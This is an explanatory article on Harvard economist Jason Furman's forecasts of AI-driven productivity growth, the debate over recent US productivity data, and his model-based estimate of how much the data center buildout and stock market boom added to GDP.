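# Jason Furman on generative AI, productivity and economic growth

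## Who Jason Furman is and how productivity growth is measured

Jason Furman is a Harvard economist who expects generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, to make American workers more productive without transforming the pace of economic growth. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯 (Feng Difan, 2026) reports that Furman's preferred forecast is for growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. Furman considers this normal growth and expects it to come gradually as firms learn to use the technology. He contrasts it with the 10 percent a year that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

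Jason Furman worked in the White House under President Clinton, advised President Obama for eight years, and chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) from August 2013 to January 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) likens the council to an in-house think tank. Its staff of about 35, many of them professors on leave or young people headed for doctorates, advise the president and write public reports. As a junior staffer there in the Clinton years, Furman tracked economic data, drafted memos and worked on the administration's forecast. He now co-teaches Harvard's introductory economics course, the largest at the university, and is a nonresident senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research organization in Washington. According to Harvard Magazine's *Jason Furman to Lead Center for Business and Government*, he also directs the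 Kennedy School's center on business and government.

Furman disclosed "consulting" for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among his outside activities for the most recent reporting period, according to Harvard Kennedy School, which publishes its professors' disclosures. The school says some listed activities are paid, some are unpaid and some cover only expenses, but it does not specify which applies here. The connection is relevant when Furman vouches for what AI systems can do, although his growth forecast is modest by the industry's standards.

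### Output per hour and total factor productivity

Furman states his forecast in terms of labor productivity. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives the usual definition: gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, divided by the number of hours people work. It follows that GDP can grow in only two ways, through more hours or through more output from each hour:

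growth of GDP ≈ growth of hours worked + growth of labor productivity

If hours worked rise by 0.5 percent in a year and productivity, measured as output per hour, rises by 2 percent, GDP rises by about 2.5 percent. Longer working weeks add to GDP but not to productivity.

Small differences in productivity growth compound over time. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 percent a year and in about 28 years at 2.5 percent. Productivity growth also affects federal debt. The National Academies cite a projection by the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for Congress, that if productivity growth were half a percentage point above the baseline, federal debt relative to GDP would be about 40 percent lower by 2052.

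An hour of work can yield more because the worker has more equipment, or because people have found a better way to use the equipment and labor they already had. Economists use total factor productivity to isolate the better methods. It is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains, and the St. Louis Fed describes the calculation as one that effectively holds capital per worker fixed. In the standard accounting:

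growth of labor productivity ≈ growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

Suppose capital's share is one third and capital per hour grows by 3 percent. Labor productivity then rises by 1 percent even if nobody has discovered a better way of doing anything.

This difference matters for AI because firms are buying enormous quantities of computing equipment. Fortune (2026) reported in May that US labor productivity had made solid gains in recent years, while total factor productivity had grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Heavy investment could produce such a gap without any improvement in how firms work. Total factor productivity is also calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in measuring output, hours or capital. Researchers at the Federal Reserve, whom Fortune quotes, add that a long period of high growth is hard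 to recognize while it is happening. Furman's forecast concerns output per hour, so extra equipment and better methods would both count toward it.

### Demand and supply

Furman also separates AI's effect on demand from its effect on supply. Demand is what households, firms and government spend, and supply is what the economy can produce. AI adds to demand when a company builds a data center or a shareholder spends some of their gains from technology stocks. It adds to supply when it lets the same people produce more.

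For example, a town with a GDP of $5 million whose residents work 100,000 hours a year produces $50 per hour worked. The next year, a company could pay $100,000 for a data center building, with local people who had been out of work spending 2,000 hours constructing it. Alternatively, nothing could be built, but new software could let the existing workforce produce $100,000 more in the same hours.

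| | GDP | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | $5.0 million | 100,000 | $50 |
| Data center construction | $5.1 million | 102,000 | $50 |
| Better software | $5.1 million | 100,000 | $51 |

GDP grows by 2 percent either way. But the construction work depended on some people being unemployed, and it ends when the building is finished. The software raises output for as long as the town uses it.

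The United States had little idle labor in late 2026. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, notes that the Federal Reserve already considered the economy at full employment, with inflation above its target. Extra spending in those conditions tends to push up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. He estimates that the data center buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He still considers AI's effect on demand large and clear. He also thinks a small increase in supply is beginning, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large."

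### What he argued before ChatGPT

Furman was writing about AI and the economy well before chatbots made the subject popular. On July 7, 2016, while chairing the CEA, he gave a speech at New York University called "Is This Time Different?" According to the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016), he favored pursuing AI and rejected both very pessimistic and highly optimistic views of how automation would affect work. He said labor markets could adjust when technology made some work obsolete, but that past adjustments had also brought more inequality and that, without the right policies, some people might leave the workforce. That December, he and four other senior officials signed a White House report on the same questions, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

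After leaving office, Furman set out the evidence at greater length in *AI and the Economy* (2018), a review he wrote with Robert Seamans of New York University. The review starts with the slowdown in productivity growth. In 36 of 37 advanced economies, productivity grew more slowly from 2006 to 2016 than in the decade before, and average annual growth fell from 2.7 percent to 1.0 percent. AI appealed to Furman and Seamans as a possible remedy.

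Furman and Seamans were optimistic largely because earlier technologies had raised productivity, including steam engines in nineteenth-century Britain, electrification in early twentieth-century factories and, more recently, information technology. Many economists thought AI might be another general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. For a numerical estimate, Furman and Seamans looked to industrial robots, which are easier to measure than AI. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had estimated that robots added 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. That was roughly a tenth of all growth in those years and similar to the effect of steam in Britain. The estimate is a useful comparison but only a rough guide to AI, because about half of the robots shipped in the United States in 2016 went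 to the car industry, whereas software that handles language has uses in almost any office.

By 2018, AI had been improving quickly but productivity had not. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attributed this to delay, because a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms have made other investments to go with it, as happened with electricity and the integrated circuit. Furman and Seamans also cited two less encouraging findings. Robert Gordon had pointed out that decades of exponential improvement in computer chips brought no comparable improvement in productivity, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found that in many fields it takes more and more research to get the same gain. Both sides could accept the slow figures of 2018 but disagreed about whether faster growth would follow, and there was very little data from individual firms to settle the question.

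Furman and Seamans's review started from the view that AI was still too small to have affected the labor market much. Over the previous decade, employment had grown faster than forecasters expected and GDP more slowly. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would have jumped and employment would have fallen short of forecasts. The review then described several ways a new technology affects employment. It can displace workers in the industry that adopts it and create jobs elsewhere, as when warehouses and call centers took on more people than department stores had let go. It makes people richer, so they spend more on services such as restaurants and travel. It also often takes over particular tasks while leaving the rest of the job to a person.

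Evidence on which of these effects was larger was mixed. A German study found that each additional robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for the loss, while Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in the American car industry. Long-run and cross-country data were more reassuring. US unemployment had cycled around 4 or 5 percent for more than a century of technical change. Workers in Luxembourg produced far more per hour than workers in Italy but did not work correspondingly fewer hours. Furman and Seamans concluded that, to a first approximation, AI would not displace labor overall.

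They worried about which workers would be hurt as the economy adjusted. Employment can hold up because wages fall for people whose skills a machine replaces, which raises inequality. The CEA under Furman had calculated, from ratings by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that jobs paying less than $20 an hour had an 83 percent probability of automation, against 4 percent for jobs paying more than $40. Estimates of the total share of jobs at risk were unreliable. Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at high risk, while an OECD report that used data on individual workers put the figure at 9 percent. Both found less-educated workers more exposed, and these workers were already leaving the labor force. The share of men who were working or looking for work had fallen from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016, mostly among those with no more than a high school degree.

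Furman and Seamans allowed that AI might break with the past. Change might be rapid enough to affect the whole economy at once, in which case adjustment could take decades and unemployment could rise substantially in the meantime. Or AI might take over a wider range of abilities that only people had until then. They wrote that either would require something closer to a "general AI" that works across the economy. The systems of 2018 mostly made prediction cheaper, so they expected a series of disruptions to particular industries and skills. That description of AI has held up less well than their historical comparisons. By November 2026 Furman was describing AI as an outstanding research assistant that could write decent economics papers with almost no human input.

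### What he has said since late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Furman's work on AI over the next few years included a book chapter on regulating it, Furman (2025), but most of his statements on AI and productivity date from late 2025 or later.

His reading of the current data appears to have shifted during that time. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, published in March 2026, the economist Alex Imas wrote that Furman "now agrees" with Brynjolfsson that a boost from AI is showing up in the national productivity figures. This implies that Furman had doubted it earlier, but the description is Imas's, and Furman's own later remarks are more cautious. Furman has also changed his account of which workers are at risk, who were mainly low-paid in 2018 but included mathematicians and junior White House economists among those he named in 2026. There is less sign that he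 has changed his view of how large the eventual gain will be, because the 2018 review offered the robot estimate as supporting evidence and not as a forecast for AI.

Guggenheim reported in a Washington Post newsletter that Furman had joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers in signing a statement that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time. This is compatible with his more moderate forecast of 2.5 percent, because the statement concerns what may happen over the next ten years, while the forecast is what he thinks most likely. But his signature suggests that he gives some weight to outcomes well outside that forecast.

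His main statements in this period include:

- December 8, 2025: On the Hidden Forces podcast, Furman (2025), in *AI Bubble, Inflation, and the Limits of Monetary Policy*, discussed whether AI was a bubble and where in the service sector he expected the largest productivity gains.
- June 9, 2026: He contributed to a Wall Street Journal feature on AI and jobs, Furman (2026), in *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*.
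- July 25, 2026: Yicai published his forecast of about 2.5 percent, along with his estimate that AI may have added roughly half a percentage point to productivity since 2019.
- October 23, 2026: Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, covered the launch of Econvitals, Furman's website of largely AI-written economic analysis. Furman told Irwin that he would choose current AI systems over 20 CEA staff members.
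- November 1, 2026: Furman defended and refined that remark after former colleagues objected.
- November 9, 2026: Furman published his estimates of how much the data center buildout and the stock market boom had added to GDP.
- November 18, 2026: He recorded a podcast, Furman (2026), in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, about a system he built that turns a one-sentence request into a finished research paper.

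## His forecast: faster productivity growth, but no explosion

In July 2026, Furman told Yicai's 冯 that he expects output per hour to grow by 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would rise by 28 percent over ten years, compared with 16 percent at the earlier pace of 1.5 percent a year and 159 percent at the 10 percent he rejects.

Furman's extra percentage point a year is roughly what earlier technologies added. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, that past technologies of comparable breadth raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Furman's figure also lies between two well-known estimates for AI that the computer scientist Boaz Barak cites in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about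 0.1 points a year to GDP growth, and Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5.

Before ChatGPT, Furman was forecasting from historical averages. *The Great Stagnation, another voice heard from, Jason Furman* (2020) quotes an interview in which he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was "an economic realist." He said that if productivity grew over the next 50 years as it had over the last 50, GDP would grow by about 2 percent a year or slightly less. In October 2025, on the New York Times podcast episode *Is the A.I. Boom Just Vibes?* (2025), he said it was hard to put a number on the AI boom, although "there's something enormous going on here." Nine months later, he forecast productivity growth one percentage point above its 2010s pace.

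### Why he expects gradual gains

In his forecast, Furman treats AI much like steam, electricity and computing, the general-purpose technologies he and Seamans discussed in 2018. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why the type of technology matters for growth. The light bulb made people more productive by letting them see their work, but the gains stopped once every workplace had one. Output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing at its old rate. The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, had a longer effect. Manufacturers first saved energy by replacing the belts that carried power to each machine. They then found they could rearrange the whole factory, which raised productivity again. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is more like the dynamo, because it is spreading widely, prompting other inventions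 and still improving.

Such gains can take a long time to arrive. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity statistics. The San Francisco Fed (2026) recounts that firms needed motors, power lines and a grid before they could begin to redesign work around electricity. Furman has compared data center spending with the building of internet infrastructure during the dot-com boom, Gizmodo reported, but his comparison was about investment, not how soon it paid off.

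In the Yicai interview, Furman divided today's firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired many people to explore AI and have not yet learned to use it well. Most have not adopted it on a significant scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and made large gains. He expects the struggling firms to find productive uses for AI and the firms that have not adopted it to start doing so.

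The proportions are Furman's rough estimates, but other evidence fits them. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford has found "a small cohort of power users" who do in hours what used to take weeks. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, in which the gains executives perceived were larger than the gains researchers could measure.

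Economists call the pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. Suppose a company's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $50,000 of goods, or $50 an hour. The company then hires people for another 100 hours a week to work out how to use AI. Production does not change, so output per hour falls to about $45. Two years later the new system works, and the company produces $60,000 of goods a week in the original 1,000 hours, or $60 an hour.

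Part of the early fall is a measurement error. Syverson points out that redesigning a company produces something of lasting value, just as building an office does. National accounts count the office as output but usually miss the redesign. Once the redesign is in use, the accounts also fail to count it as an input, so they then overstate productivity growth. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for other technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade, with a cumulative error of 10 percent or more.

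Furman's last premise is that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do. Productivity could therefore keep rising for some time even if the models stopped improving. He does not think weak technology is holding firms back. In November 2026 he wrote that complaints about AI making things up were "barely relevant" to current AI agents. But growth from catching up, like growth from the light bulb, would end once every firm had caught up, unless AI kept improving or led to further inventions.

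A made-up example shows how Furman's three groups of firms could add a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and why his forecast depends as much on the speed of adoption as on the size of the gains. Suppose all firms are the same size, and AI has raised productivity by 20 percent at a tenth of them, lowered it by 3 percent at three tenths and left the rest unchanged. Average productivity is then about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. If the remaining firms take 20 years to reach the same 20 percent gain, AI adds about 0.9 points a year to growth over that period. If they take ten years, it adds about 1.7 points a year.

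### What the productivity data show

US productivity growth has picked up, but economists disagree about why. Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise productivity. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the pickup mostly reflects an ordinary adjustment in the labor market. Their growth figures are similar, though they cover different periods.

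| Economist | Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Earlier pace for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Since late 2019 | 2.1% | About 1.5% |
| Syverson | Since mid-2022 | 2.2% | About 1.5% (2010s) |
| Luck | Since 2022 | 2.4% | About 1.3% (2013–2019) |
| Brynjolfsson | 2025 | 2.7% | 1.4% (past decade) |

As late as May 2025, Furman wrote on Bluesky that productivity was just where the Congressional Budget Office had expected it to be before the pandemic. By July 2026 he thought AI had helped, but he did not credit it with most of the pickup. At 2.1 percent a year, output per hour would have risen by about 14 percent since late 2019, compared with 10 percent at the old pace. He estimated that AI had added half a percentage point in total, which would be roughly an eighth of the extra four points.

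A total of half a point is also small compared with the forecast. If all of it came after ChatGPT's release, AI has been adding about 0.14 points a year, and that contribution would have to grow about sevenfold to reach a full point a year. Furman's forecast therefore depends mainly on his argument about adoption.

Brynjolfsson's higher estimate came after the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. GDP had kept growing at a healthy rate, so each hour of work must have produced more than economists had thought. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase," although he cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. He has a bet with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about new technology. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here.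 And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 through 2029. Based on Furman's figure of 2.1 percent, Brynjolfsson appeared to be ahead by mid-2026, but he could win even if AI contributed little to the growth.

The main problem with crediting AI for the faster productivity growth is timing. Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out and while spending on AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which could have raised productivity by moving people into more productive work. Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. They find only small effects from AI so far but expect them to become large and lasting, which is close to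 Furman's position.

Luck argues instead that the pickup came about because many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and later let their workforces shrink relative to output. Output per hour rose because hours grew more slowly, while output grew at about its earlier pace. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth sped up to about 5 percent a year. Luck also found that the industries that had held on to the most workers later cut back the most on hours, but none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted either the cutbacks or faster productivity growth. If he is right, the gains may not last. However, his detailed industry data end in 2024, so they would not show most of what newer AI systems have done.

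Other comparisons between industries are more favorable to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI arrived, output per hour in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Syverson found that sectors with more AI use tended to have larger productivity pickups through 2025, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, where productivity jumped despite little use of AI, but he warned against relying on that result.

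Total factor productivity, which excludes gains from added equipment, gives the most pessimistic picture. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that better methods did not explain the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation total factor productivity was falling in 2026. He said growth in output per hour had also slowed that year, whereas Furman said it had recently sped up. Luck cites a San Francisco Fed measure that also adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines, which rose just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

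Furman could answer that a J-curve produces this kind of weakness while firms are learning. But the same weak numbers would appear if AI had little effect, and a J-curve that can last more than a decade is hard to disprove. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts the comparison with earlier technologies. He thinks AI automates something fundamentally different from what computers automated and will struggle to match even the brief computer boom, when output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year. Furman's forecast requires AI to come close to that peak.

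### The case for much faster growth

Many people in the AI industry think Furman's forecast is far too low. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth of 30 percent or more is possible within a decade.

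The economic argument is that AI could remove a limit that earlier machines left in place. A company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less output. If AI can do the people's work too, the economy can use part of its output to make more AI workers, which produce still more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. Barak illustrates the scale with a standard formula in which output is proportional to capital^0.4 × labor^0.6. Adding the equivalent of 10 million workers to a US labor force of 160 million would raise GDP by about 4 percent, and doubling the labor force would raise it by about 50 percent.

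This argument attacks Furman's comparison with electricity and computing, since neither could stand in for workers across the whole economy. A reply he could make is that the work AI cannot do would hold back everything else. Barak, who thanks Furman for comments on his essay, explains the idea with a simplified model from the economist Benjamin Jones. If ρ is the share of work that AI cannot do, and λ is how many times more productive AI makes the rest, then productivity rises by a factor of:

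1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)

If AI can do half of all work, productivity can at most double, however good the AI is, because people still have to do the other half. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much work AI would have to take over for the growth forecasts to come true. To lift growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent for ten years, AI would have to do about 9 percent of all work at almost no cost. To lift it to 10 percent over the same period, AI would have to do about 55 percent.

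Past experience supports the smaller number. Barak notes that automation has historically spread slowly and steadily, and that US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, computers and the internet. But bottlenecks can also be an argument against Furman. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses work by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who call bottlenecks "weak links" and suggest that output would be only about 4 percent higher by 2040. An extra percentage point of growth a year would make it about 15 percent higher. In simulations by researchers at Epoch AI, however, even severe bottlenecks usually didn't prevent growth from accelerating rapidly, although the researchers considered some of those results too extreme to be plausible.

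Barak thinks AI could break with history mainly because it is improving so fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Barak assumed that this length would double every six months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If long tasks are rarer than short ones in proportion to their length, each doubling halves the share of work that AI cannot do. At Barak's slower rate, the share of an industry's tasks that AI can do would rise from half to 97 percent in two years.

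Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive, partly because it ignores the time firms take to adopt what is available. Furman has already made the same point in his remarks to Yicai about unused capability. It is the best-supported part of his case, since most firms still use AI very little after years of rapid progress. Its weakness is that AI might shorten the delay. Electrification was slow partly because people had to redesign each factory, and capable AI agents could do some of the equivalent work themselves. Barak also allows that firms might suddenly start using AI abilities they had left unused.

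Another argument for fast growth is that AI can speed up research, including research on AI. Baily and colleagues compare AI to the microscope, which made later discoveries easier. Carollo and colleagues mention AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, and the use of AI coding tools to build better AI. If each improvement speeds up the next, past technologies are a poor guide to the size of the gains from AI.

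Furman and Seamans partly answered this in 2018 by citing evidence that many fields need more and more research to achieve the same progress. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 without a matching rise in productivity growth. Furman could also draw on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research. But AI might increase research effort far more than fourfold, so the record since 1980 does not rule out a much larger effect than Furman expects.

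Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory but argue that it requires several conditions to hold together. AI would have to automate work quickly across the economy and cause an explosion in new technology. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, firms would have to invest enough to produce it, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do no serious economic damage. Furman has made the point about slow adoption himself and could cite the other conditions in support of his forecast. But Moll and Imas consider GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. If hours worked grew by half a percent a year, Furman's forecast would imply GDP growth of only about 3 percent.

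Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate the productivity gain that would justify what companies are spending on AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expect at least to break even, and that the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. They find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise 2.7-fold. That would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the annual gain was similar to that of the information technology boom of the 1990s. It is also close to Furman's forecast.

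Wachter and Wachter get much faster growth by allowing for further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50 percent chance of another jump in each of two years, which could bring the total gain by 2030 to as much as 58 points. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty rather than deriving it from the investment figures. Over the long run, they expect growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. Their model challenges Furman's reliance on past technologies to judge how large the gains will be. He could reply that investment reflects only what companies expect to earn, and that many such expectations proved wrong in the dot-com boom, to which he has compared today's spending.

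## How much AI spending has added to GDP so far

In late September 2025, Furman posted a calculation on X that financial analysts soon repeated. Investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. Without those two categories, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent.

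A small category of spending can account for most GDP growth if it expands rapidly while the rest of the economy barely grows. Its contribution is its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Spending that makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 28 percent adds about 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth. If the other 96 percent of the economy grows by 0.1 percent, it adds about 0.1 points, so the small category accounts for 92 percent of total growth.

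This method, called growth accounting, divides up growth according to what people bought. Working out how much growth AI caused requires an estimate of what would have happened without the boom. Furman drew this distinction about a month later in an interview that Buyside Digest published as *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, calling the 92 percent figure a "mechanical accounting exercise."

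Furman thought the economy would still have grown without AI. When he published the calculation, he said that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, which would have helped other industries grow. Very roughly, he thought this growth might have replaced half of what AI contributed. In the interview, he added that the country would also have imported fewer chips, but that the rising stock market was supporting consumer spending, which his calculation did not credit to AI. Taking all this into account, he guessed that data centers were responsible for about half of growth.

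American companies would also have bought many computers anyway. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, allows for this in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, using a broader group of categories that includes research and power construction. Investment in these categories added 0.4 points a year to GDP growth from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025, so only the difference of about 0.35 points could plausibly be due to AI. In *Data Center Investment Moves Macro Needle*, Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global compare similar categories with their 2011–2022 trend and find that spending above that trend made GDP about half a point larger in the second quarter of 2025.

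### The size of the buildout and the role of imports

The buildout has since grown much larger. By late 2026, according to Furman, companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on US data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. This already exceeds the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects total investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, this would exceed the booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications.

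Much of the money leaves the country. Because GDP counts only domestic production, statisticians subtract imports from total spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

When a company buys $10 million of servers from abroad, investment rises by $10 million, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP does not change. When it spends $10 million on American labor and materials for the building that houses them, GDP rises by $10 million.

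Furman assumes that imports account for 75 percent of the data center spending above its earlier trend. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers and 80 percent for communications equipment, but only about 10 percent for construction. Spending above trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, so about 1 percent of GDP was spent on imports and about 0.3 percent on American output.

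The 75 percent import share is uncertain, and a ten-point change in it would change the American portion by 0.13 percent of GDP. Furman notes that trade data suggest the share could be even higher. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates imply a lower share. He estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion going to computing equipment and the rest to the building and its power supply. At Furman's import rates for computers and construction, about 65 percent of that money would go abroad. But companies also install new chips in existing buildings, so equipment probably makes up more of national spending than of the cost of a new campus.

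The overall trade balance has changed little despite the surge in equipment imports (di Giovanni 2026, *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?*, New York Fed). Furman finds that the AI-related part of the trade deficit has surged while the rest has shrunk. His arithmetic holds if tariffs or something else reduced other imports. But if the buildout itself reduced them, for example by raising interest rates and discouraging other purchases, it subtracted less from GDP through imports than his arithmetic implies.

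### What Furman's simulation found

In November 2026, Furman estimated the counterfactual with FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and its builders estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. The Fed publishes the model's code, and Furman worked with it using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommends the exercise to readers who want a "more general equilibrium view," one that includes how a change in one market affects the others.

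Furman first calculated how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and grew to 1.3 percent of GDP. He then added this excess to the model, with three quarters of it going to imports. The rest creates income for American workers and companies, who spend some of it. The Fed in the model follows a fixed rule, gradually raising interest rates as inflation rises and as output rises relative to what the economy can produce. Higher rates hold back other spending.

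The buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. The effect on GDP is about the same as the amount spent on American output, which suggests that, in the model, extra spending by people who earn money from the buildout roughly offsets the spending lost to higher interest rates. Including the stock market boom doubles the effect on GDP. Furman also simulated the buildout through the end of 2028 under two assumptions about its future size.

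| Scenario | Data center spending above trend | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, buildout alone | 1.3% of GDP | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Third quarter of 2026, with stock market boom | 1.3% of GDP | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| End of 2028, buildout levels off | 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| End of 2028, buildout keeps growing | Rises by another 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

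If AI spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, its effect on GDP soon levels off too. Steady data center construction keeps GDP higher than it would otherwise be, but only an increase in construction adds to growth.

AI's role in the simulation is much smaller than Furman guessed a year earlier. An increase of 0.6 percent since mid-2024 is about a quarter of a point a year. EPI puts GDP growth during 2025 at 2.2 percent, so AI's share would be about an eighth, compared with the half he had suggested. The periods differ, and the simulation leaves out software, which the 2025 calculation included, but the main difference in method is how imports are treated. Luisa Carpinelli, Filippo Natoli and Marco Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, when investment in AI and information technology gave demand an outsized boost but contributed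 less to GDP growth.

*U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (UH News, 2026) reports a higher estimate by Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi, who also looked at both AI investment and stock market wealth. He estimated that without them, growth over the previous year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower. Gangnes agreed with Furman that imports limited the effect, and he thought the country would probably have avoided a recession without AI.

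Furman says his result comes from "just one model" and that a full answer would require several approaches. He also assumes that people form expectations from past patterns in the data. If households instead planned for a richer future because of what AI can do, they might spend more now, but long-term interest rates might also rise sooner, so it is unclear whether the effect on GDP would be larger or smaller. The simulation also excludes any gain in productivity, including the value of what the data centers produce once they are running. The 0.3 percent is therefore an estimate of what building data centers has added to GDP, and AI's total contribution could be larger.

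### The stock market and the risk of a reversal

Furman thinks the stock market has mattered more than the data centers. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

Shareholders who become richer spend some of their gains, which economists call a wealth effect. EPI used a standard estimate that each additional dollar of stock wealth raises spending by about 2 cents. The effect per dollar is small, but American households own about $40 trillion in shares. EPI judged the wealth effect larger than the effect of AI investment, probably in part because households spend much of their money on services that American workers provide, such as restaurants and health care, while data center owners spend most of theirs on imported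 equipment.

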